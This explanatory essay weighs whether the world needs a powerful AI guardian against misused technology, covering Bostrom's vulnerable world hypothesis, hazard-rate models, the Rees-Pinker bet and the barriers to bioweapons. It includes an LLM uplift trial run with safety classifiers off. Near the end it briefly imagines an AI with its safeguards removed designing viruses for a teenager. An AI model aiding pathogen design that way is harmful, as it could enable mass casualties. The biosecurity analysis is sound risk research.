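# Would a future without a powerful AI guardian face a higher risk of catastrophe from misused technology?

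## The claim and what it assumes

An AI guardian is an AI system with enough knowledge and power to detect and stop catastrophic misuse of technology by anyone, anywhere. Nobody has built one. Supporters of building one worry that advances in biology, nuclear physics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) may give more and more people the power to kill millions, and that sooner or later somebody will use it. Critics reply that police, treaties, vaccines and other existing protections can keep up with the danger, or that an AI strong enough to stop everyone else would be an even greater danger.

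Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way.

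Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret and failed. Few colleagues would stop publishing without being told why, and telling them would spread the secret. Physics would keep advancing anyway, until an inventive student could work it out. A government ban on nuclear research would also fail. The authorities would have to close university physics departments without publicly explaining why, and the dismissed staff and students would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and some of those would boast about it or publish it in protest. Foreign scientists would also make the discovery independently.

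The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. Governments would probably be willing to try this after a few cities had been destroyed, but civilised life depends too heavily on metal to remove it, shards of glass are everywhere, and people would hide batteries. Enforcement would require paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build any more.

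Scarce fissile material keeps nuclear bombs out of private hands. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, or roughly $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. The American B83 bomb cost even less for its yield, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. No law of nature guarantees that the next dangerous invention will have a similar bottleneck.

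### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises the story into a hypothesis. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- **Limited preventive policing.** Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a destructive act before anyone carries it out. States today cannot do this reliably enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
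- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. A 15% death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of world population. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government, and the danger of a much smaller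 disaster could be enough.

The hypothesis is conditional and does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability begins when someone discovers the dangerous technique and ends if affordable protection becomes available. Until then, changing one of the three conditions may still stabilise the world.

Two of the several types of vulnerability bear directly on misuse. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release,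 the world would count as vulnerable, because one success would be enough. If almost anyone could destroy one city, no single attacker could devastate civilisation, but hundreds could, even without knowing of each other.

A Type-2a vulnerability is a technology that gives states or other powerful actors both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, especially missile submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither gained much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, one warhead can destroy others from further away, and nobody can see a launch coming. In that world, whoever strikes first comes through fairly well and the other side is destroyed, so leaders with ordinary motives might attack out of fear alone.

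The remedies differ accordingly. Watching every citizen would help against a lone bomb-maker, but it does nothing to restrain the government that does the watching, and for Type-2a cases Bostrom looks to global governance. A guardian that covered both would have to overrule states as well as catch individuals, which is a far larger grant of power. (His other two types are Type-2b, in which a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming, and Type-0, in which a technology with a hidden risk causes devastation by accident.)

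### The friendly world as a rival starting point

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not try to prove it, though he thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. The hypotheses also use different thresholds. A technology certain to kill a fifth of humanity, and no more, would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition but could leave it friendly by Nielsen's.

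Nielsen says that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts still treat it as obvious. One argument for it is that if some simple arrangement of matter could wreck the planet, it would have turned up by accident during billions of years, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen accepts that this is some evidence against destructive forms of matter that random events could easily produce. But there are so many possible arrangements of, say, water molecules that the whole history of the Earth has sampled only a vanishingly small fraction of them, and people who understand water do not search at random. He argues that dangerous weapons come from "improved understanding directing a search", so a long period without catastrophe before that understanding existed is poor evidence about what happens afterwards.

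Such a search might find what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedure that is almost impossible to govern. To show how one could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and dunes of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that hidden recipes are conceivable, but not how likely they are on Earth.

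Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, that ordinary fire is a milder case on the real Earth. One person can start a fire for free and cause enormous damage. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. This is a warning, but it also shows a society living with a cheap means of destruction by building protection into nearly everything.

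Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way, because both concern all the technologies that people might ever invent. Nielsen suspects that opinions depend heavily on professional background, because physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists have had less reason to expect them. Any stated probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement.

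### The argument for a guardian, step by step

Even a true vulnerable world hypothesis would not show that anyone should build a guardian. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the restriction of technology and the reform of motives, so he turns to policing and governance. He gives AI a part in the surveillance but does not argue for an AI in charge, and he offers no verdict on whether such powers would be desirable all things considered. The argument for a guardian needs more premises, and in full it runs as follows:

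1. Destructive capability spreads to more actors, or the incentives to use it grow sharper.
2. Someone tries to use it.
3. Ordinary institutions fail to prevent the attempt.
4. Defences fail to keep the damage below catastrophe once the attack has begun.
5. A guardian would succeed where these failed, and would add less risk than it removes.

The risk without a guardian is the probability that steps 1 to 4 all happen, found by multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these probabilities is one half over some period. The risk is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. If any one of the four is close to zero, so is the product. Step 5 compares this risk with the risk under a guardian. Let *R* be the risk without a guardian, *r* the part of it that the guardian would fail to prevent, and *g* the risk that the guardian itself adds.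 The guardian lowers total risk only if *R* − *r* is greater than *g*. With the illustrative figures, even a guardian that prevented all misuse would lower total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were below about 6%.

Critics have disputed every step of this argument. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that destructive capability is spreading and says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Without such a trend, the argument cannot rest on extrapolation, but a sudden jump in capability, like the one in the easy nukes story, is still possible.

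Others doubt that anyone would use the capability. Most people don't want to end the world, and Bostrom notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller put the probability of nuclear war consistently very low. This doubt is harder to sustain for small groups. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders worked to bring about the apocalypse and repeatedly attacked people with chemical and biological weapons, though with only limited success.

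Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. They responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol, and they could respond to engineered viruses by controlling synthesis equipment and screening genetic sequences. He accepts that this works when dangers grow slowly, but he worries about a sudden leap like the one that surprised Admiral William Leahy, a former teacher of physics and chemistry who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

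The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* challenges the claim that defence would fail. It treats some inventions as antidotes to others, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment against bioterrorism, or stronger buildings and scattered settlement against easy nukes. If every black ball has an antidote, faster and broader research makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a world with all possible technologies would be safe. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep the advantage even in that world. And even where an antidote is possible, it could be developed too late to prevent a catastrophe.

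The same essay disputes step 5, the promise of a net reduction in risk, for the case of a global surveillance state. It argues that such a state would probably persecute dissenters to stay in power, and that states have carried out many of the deadliest events in history. An AI guardian would not share every motive of a human regime, so this history applies to it only in part. But the essay also compares a surveillance state to a powerful AI, since in both cases people must trust an agent they can no longer easily remove.

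Any one of these objections is enough to defeat the argument, but only if it holds for every technology that matters. For example, the argument may fail for nuclear bombs because uranium is scarce, but still hold for pathogens.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim has a weak version, that civilisation needs some strong safeguard it does not yet have, and a strong version, that only a very powerful AI would be enough. Evidence that present institutions would fail supports the weak version, but the strong version also requires that much larger human institutions and better defences would fail.

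If the hypothesis is true, Bostrom's analysis supports something close to the weak claim. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing surveillance technology could stabilise a considerable part of the Type-1 range. He also grants that a single dominant superpower could, in theory, supply the global authority his argument calls for.

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, defends the strong claim. Dual-use technologies, which serve both helpful and harmful ends, are giving non-state actors new offensive power, and Torres argues that this same spread undermines the capacity of states to enforce the law. More surveillance by states would then rely on an institution that is itself losing its grip. The only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. (A singleton is a single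 decision-making agency at the highest level in the world.)

The claim depends largely on whether new technology weakens states faster than it strengthens them. Bostrom sees a robust trend towards states that can monitor their citizens more closely, at least in the physical world; encryption makes the picture online less clear. Even if states did lose control and every other alternative failed, that would not show that an AI guardian works, and the strong claim would still require the AI to be friendly.

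### Two futures without a guardian

A future without a guardian could be one where nobody builds very powerful AI, or one where many such systems exist and none is in charge. In the first case, dangerous knowledge spreads at roughly the pace of human science, and institutions have some time to adapt.

Nielsen considers a world with many superintelligent systems, which outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He expects them to reduce the expertise that an attacker needs and perhaps to uncover recipes for ruin that would otherwise have taken centuries to find. Safeguards inside one company's system would not remove this danger, because armies, open-source groups and malicious users could build or adapt other systems without them. Unless one organisation becomes totally dominant, he foresees conflicts between the parties that control these systems,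 and he thinks the world almost entirely lacks the governance to handle them. He acknowledges that defenders would have powerful AI too, but nothing guarantees that it would help them as much as it helps attackers.

The answer can therefore depend on what a guardian is compared with. Someone might think a guardian would be safer than several rival superintelligences but more dangerous than a world that had never built any. A guardian is a very powerful AI, so trying to build one means giving up a world without such systems, and the attempt could produce several rivals instead of one guardian.

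## How wider access becomes a yearly risk

Multiplying the steps from spreading capability to catastrophe gives the risk over one fixed period, but a civilisation has to survive one period after another. Its prospects therefore depend on a rate. The hazard rate is the expected number of catastrophes per year, given that none has happened yet. For attacks by individuals and small groups, it is the product of five quantities:

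*hazard rate = capable actors × share willing × attempts per year × chance of success × share not intercepted*

A capable actor can carry out the whole attack, from making the weapon to delivering it. The share willing is the fraction of capable actors who would choose to attack, and attempts per year is how often each of them tries. The chance of success depends on the attackers' competence and on vaccines, shelters and other defences that could keep the damage below catastrophe. The share not intercepted is the fraction of attempts that the police or a guardian fail to stop.

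### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 800,000 people could make and release a weapon that devastates civilisation. On average, one in a million such people is willing to use it, each willing person makes one attempt every ten years, one attempt in ten succeeds, and nobody intercepts any attempts.

| Quantity | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 800,000 | 800,000 |
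| Share willing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 willing people |
| Attempts per year by each | 0.1 | 0.08 attempts a year |
| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.008 catastrophes a year |
| Share not intercepted | 1 | 0.008 catastrophes a year |

The 0.8 willing people are an average. At some times there would be nobody, at others two or three.

The chance of getting through *T* years without a catastrophe is exp(−rate × *T*), where exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. At a rate of 0.008 a year, the exponent over a century is −0.8, which gives a 45% chance of survival and a 55% chance of catastrophe. Raising 0.992, the chance of surviving one year, to the power of 100 gives almost the same answer. Multiplying 0.008 by 100 gives 80%, which is too high because it includes further catastrophes after the first has already ruined civilisation.

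Now suppose the police intercept 99% of attempts. The rate falls to 0.00008 a year and the risk over a century to 0.8%. Supporters of a guardian hope for this kind of improvement, but a hundredfold cut in any other input would lower the risk just as much. For example, governments could restrict the dangerous technique to 8,000 people, or better defences could reduce the chance of success from one in ten to one in a thousand.

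The same sensitivity makes the result unreliable. If one input is ten times too low, the true risk over a century is above 99.9%, and if one is ten times too high, it is about 8%. Nobody is likely to estimate all five inputs to within a factor of ten for a weapon that hasn't been invented.

### Constant and falling rates

If the yearly rate of catastrophe stays constant and above zero, the chance of survival, exp(−rate × *T*), shrinks towards zero as the years pass. Interception at a fixed level can therefore delay catastrophe, but it cannot make a civilisation permanently safe. Even with 99% interception, the chance of catastrophe in the example reaches one half after about 8,700 years, and the chance of survival falls to 0.03% after 100,000 years.

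For civilisation to have a chance of never suffering the catastrophe, the yearly risk has to keep falling, and fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Suppose the original rate of 0.008 falls by 1% every year. The yearly risks then add up to 0.8 over the whole future, the same total as a century at the constant rate, and civilisation has a 45% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

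A slower decline is not enough to keep the chance of survival from eventually approaching zero. Suppose the yearly risk instead falls to half its starting value after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. It still approaches zero, but its sum over the years grows without limit. The chance of survival is about 30% after 1,000 years and 12% after 10,000.

### Sotos's model

A physician, John Sotos, has applied the same reasoning to the question of why astronomers see no other civilisations in the galaxy. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, reduces the inputs to two. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the probability that any one of them triggers it in a given year, whether through hatred, mental illness, incompetence or a badly designed safety catch. He assumes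 that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilisation. The chance of surviving *y* years is then:

*C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)*

Half of such civilisations would have ended within about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, the median survival time. The worked example corresponds to an *E* of 800,000 and a *P* of one in 100 million, which gives a median of about 87 years.

Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two such actors, a median of 1,000 years requires each to have a yearly probability of no more than 0.035%. To see how far biotechnology might raise *E*, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 articles with more than 1.5 million different author names. Almost 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles.

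If some new technique gave 10,000 of these people the power to end civilisation, and each had a one in 10 million chance of using it in a year, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years. Sotos also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write genetic programs for individual cancer patients and package them in viruses. Even if each had only a one in a billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 700 years. If the number of capable people rises by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years drops to about 190.

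Sotos's conclusion that human civilisation can expect to last decades to centuries is much weaker than it sounds. His PubMed search counts people with experience in genetics, and he accepts that far fewer of them actually engineer organisms. Nobody has yet described the civilisation-ending technique, and he chose the values of *P* without measuring them. But the calculation does show how reliable people would have to be if such a technique existed, because a *P* of one in a billion would be barely low enough with a million capable people.

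Sotos argues that civilisation could stay exposed for thousands of years even if a defence against each dangerous technology arrived much sooner, because attackers could move from one method to the next. If biology allows a million different attacks and each defence takes a year to develop, the exposure could last a million years. Each defence would also have to reach the population before the disease did. The argument assumes that each defence stops only one kind of attack, so it would fail if a single measure stopped many pathogens at once.

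Results of this kind depend heavily on what counts as the end. Sotos builds on a 2013 model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills half the population on average. Cooper found a mean survival time of 8,000 years, although these figures imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year. His model stops only when fewer than 4,000 people are left, long after anything like present civilisation would have disappeared.

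### How many successes it takes

Both formulas assume that one successful attack ends civilisation. That assumption fits a world where Bostrom's five semi-skilled people can make the pathogen, which he expects would destroy civilisation within a few years, but not a world where they can make only the small nuclear bomb.

Suppose an average of two groups a year succeed in either world. In the world of the pathogen, the chance of surviving three years is exp(−6), or about 0.25%. In the world of the bomb, attacks destroy about two cities a year. That would be horrific, but most cities would still be standing after a century. The danger there depends on whether attacks become more or less frequent. Bostrom expects the idea of such an attack to become more prominent after the first one, which would encourage imitators. But an attack would also make governments far more willing to act, so the rate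 could rise or fall.

Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would achieve surprisingly little. He suggests that halving this group might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. In the worked example, however, halving the share of people willing to misuse the technology reduces the risk over a century from 55% to 33%.

The results differ because the example fixes the technology and assumes a fairly low rate, while Bostrom considers a technology of unknown destructive power. Given an invention that lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the most that person could kill is roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of available attackers matters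 only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance of this is about 10% if the uncertainty spans three factors of ten and about 5% if it spans six.

In most of the remaining cases, half of the attackers would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. A police force that caught half of them would face the same problem.

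### The missing data series

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson complains that data are missing on all the means of harm that worry people in the technology world: guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. On lone killers, Kelly goes further and denies that any upward trend exists.

Sandberg plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. On these figures, most of the growth in destructive power has gone to states and other large organisations.

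A reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed, without giving a source, that the Soviet collapse had left large numbers of nuclear weapons unguarded. An argument based on cost does not account for theft, but as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

A better reply is that past deaths measure what attackers have done, which can differ greatly from what they could do. If a technique gave 1,000 people the power to kill millions and none of them used it, a graph of deaths would not show the change. Sotos's count of authors at least measures something closer to capability, though publishing on genetics is very different from building a weapon. The cost of tools is another possible measure. Reading the first human genome took a $3 billion project, and twenty years later reading one cost less than $1,000.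 Such figures show that biology is getting cheaper, but they don't show whether killing people with it is getting easier.

Hanson's objection therefore weakens any confident claim that the rate is rising, but it doesn't show that the rate is low. He also worries that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". People can always find an unlikely but extreme scenario that favours stronger government and another that counts against it, and he doubts that anyone can weigh them reliably.

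### A bet on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker bet on a version of this disagreement. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), an article they wrote together, gives the terms. Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", an accident with similar effects, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

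Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so rare and extreme events account for most of the total risk.

Suppose the rate had been 0.008 a year for the 50 years after 1975, when molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree limits on genetic engineering. By the survival formula, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would have been exp(−0.4), or 67%. This limits Pinker's first argument, because a clean record of this length counts against a rate of one catastrophe every ten years but can hardly distinguish the worked example from a world with no danger. And if access has widened since 1975, the early years are a poor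 guide to the present.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet ended in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 they chose a new test, under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, reported in December 2024 that none had done so and that he expected none to. Pinker told him, "I will probably win", but put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory leak. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024)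 explained that science requires people to keep updating their beliefs on all the evidence, but a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline.

The bet therefore depended on what health agencies were prepared to say, and it does little to help estimate the hazard rate. If a laboratory did cause the pandemic, that would show that biological accidents can kill millions, but it would be no evidence about how many people want to cause such deaths. Even an undisputed win for Pinker would have been weak evidence of safety. If events of this size occur at a rate of 0.008 a year, there is an 87% chance of seeing none in the 18 years from 2002, when Rees first wrote about the danger, to 2020. The episode also suggests that the data series Hanson wants would be hard to compile, since even after five years and intense study, two careful people could not agree on whether the largest candidate event belonged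 in it.

### Groups that wanted mass death

Deliberate biological attacks outside war have so far done little damage. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh made 751 people ill in Oregon but killed none. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

Two larger organisations, the Aum Shinrikyo cult and al-Qaeda, had greater ambitions. Bostrom notes that both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. The share of willing actors is therefore above zero, and such actors can have money and followers and put in years of effort. Yet neither group came close to devastating civilisation.

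The scarcity of fissile material is a large part of why terrorists have not used nuclear weapons. Pinker argues that complex plots in general are hindered by mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance, and that a single evil genius rarely achieves a great technological feat. Each additional stage also makes a plot more likely to fail. Suppose an attack has eight stages, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it, keeping the work secret and spreading the result, and the attackers have a three-in-four chance of getting through each. They would complete all eight only 10% of the time. If new technology removed four of the stages, they would succeed 32% of the time.

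Two failures are weak evidence of the true chance of success. If it were one in ten, both groups would have failed 81% of the time, and even if it were one in two, they would have done so a quarter of the time. The risk also depends on the attacker's aims. Rees and Pinker expect governments and terrorist groups with specific goals to hold back from biological weapons, because nobody can predict where a pathogen will spread. They worry more about a lone expert who thinks there are too many people and does not care who dies. Such a person would have fewer resources than Aum, but also fewer accomplices who might defect.

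### When skill and motive go together

The worked example multiplies the number of capable people by the share of willing people in the general population. This is correct only if skill and motive are unrelated. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is willing, there are 8,000 willing people. The 800,000 capable people are one in 10,000 of the population. If skill is as common among the willing as among everyone else, the expected number of willing people who can carry out an attack is 0.8.

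The true overlap may be smaller. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people are busy and do not want to commit it. According to the same article, the people who do want to rarely have the deep biological expertise that a lethal weapon requires. Long scientific training may also discourage or expose people with violent aims. If capable people are ten times less likely than others to be willing, the risk over a century in the example falls from 55% to about 8%.

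But some people might learn a skill in order to attack. Sotos treats this as the extreme case of his model. An actor who acquires the technology in order to end civilisation has a *P* of 1, so the expected survival time drops to zero, however trustworthy everyone else is. This is too pessimistic, because real attackers can fail and police catch some of them. Even so, if just one in a hundred of the 8,000 willing people in the worked example acquired the skill, there would be 80 capable attackers. The hazard rate would then be 0.8 a year, which means a single year would carry the risk that previously took a century to build up.

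The risk therefore depends only partly on how trustworthy biologists are on average. It could depend more on how many willing outsiders can become capable, which AI might change. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that powerful AI could lend intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die* describes an extreme case in which a heartbroken teenager asks an AI with its safeguards removed to design a hundred viruses and order them from an unlicensed laboratory. How much current systems help novices is a separate question, but if all 8,000 willing people had the skill and the other inputs stayed the same, there would be 80 successful attacks a year without interception. Catching 99% of them would leave 0.8 a year. Returning to the original rate of 0.008 would require stopping 99.99%.

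While few people have the skill to use a dangerous technique, ordinary measures can focus on them. Bostrom thinks such a technique may require special equipment and training at first, perhaps for several years, and that closer screening of applicants to the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk considerably in that time. Once average people can master the technique, there is no small group left to screen.

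### What forecasters expect

There is so little to measure that the available estimates of the overall rate are judgements. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster put the probability of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.8%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 3%. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the yearly rates are roughly 0.0001 and 0.0004, which are about 80 and 20 times lower than the 0.008 in the worked example. They are closer to the version with 99% interception, which is reasonable because forecasters allow for existing policing and defences and for the incompetence of would-be attackers.

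The two groups disagreed far more about extinction from an engineered pathogen, which superforecasters put at 0.01% and biorisk experts at 1%. Some commentators give much higher estimates. Noahpinion puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterror brings down civilisation at 10%, admittedly an off-the-cuff figure.

When plausible yearly rates differ this much, the overall risk depends mostly on how likely the higher rate is. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.008 or 0.00008 a year. Their overall risk for the century is the average of 55% and 0.8%, or 28%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher rate. If better evidence convinced them that the higher rate had only a one in ten chance of being correct, their overall risk would fall to about 6%. Learning which rate is correct would change their estimate far more than refining either one.

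## Biological weapons and what still limits access

Biology is the nearest real candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability, because a pathogen copies itself and can spread around the world from a single release. If every infected person infected two others, the 33rd round of infection would produce more than 8 billion new cases. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid each other, but a few rounds can carry a disease far from where it started.

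Disease has devastated whole societies before. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. They had no immunity to the disease, which Europeans had brought. A modern population might also lack immunity to a truly new pathogen, though it could develop vaccines.

This does not prove that anyone could build a pathogen that kills 15% of the world's people. Nielsen points out that viruses with each of the worst traits already exist. He accepts that nobody knows whether one virus could combine them, but he thinks there is a considerable chance that one could. In the 2000s, for example, researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. That result may not carry over to people, so the most dangerous pathogen that biology allows is still unknown.

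### The barriers to an attack

An attacker would need to know what to do, get the materials, carry out the laboratory work, test the result and release it. Some of these steps are becoming easier faster than others.

The need for specialist knowledge is the barrier weakening fastest. Scientists published most of the relevant techniques long ago, and AI has made them much easier to find and understand. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that receiving all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have also used specialised AI models to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people, but the work shows that AI can help write a complete,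 working genome.

Materials are becoming cheaper too. Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and some own benchtop synthesisers, machines that print it on site. Checks on DNA orders limit access, but only where suppliers carry them out.

Hands-on skill is a harder barrier to remove. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn much of their craft by watching others and failing repeatedly under supervision, as surgeons and plumbers do. Even moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette depends on speed, angle, temperature and feel, and students sometimes need more than 50 tries to get it right. They still have to practice even if a chatbot describes the movement to them.

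Testing and release have probably changed least. An attacker has no safe way to find out beforehand how a new pathogen will spread among people, and every trial increases the chance of an accident or discovery. Release poses separate engineering problems that vary with the organism. These difficulties help explain why biological weapons have historically come from experienced teams with institutional support.

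How much AI lowers the barriers also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, distinguishes four kinds of user. It describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. Insiders already have access to a laboratory, so safeguards inside an AI model do less to stop them. States gain less in relative terms because they start with more expertise, but even a small improvement could matter when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

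### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory experience comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

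The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy. They gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

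Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded in this task about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps monitored across the four main laboratory tasks.

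Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI made a difference. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

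Even a modest gain from AI could matter if it applied to every stage of an attack. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, imagines seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, which leaves a 0.8% chance of completing them all. If AI made three of the steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 2.1%. If it helped as much with all seven, the chance would be about 8%, roughly ten times the original.

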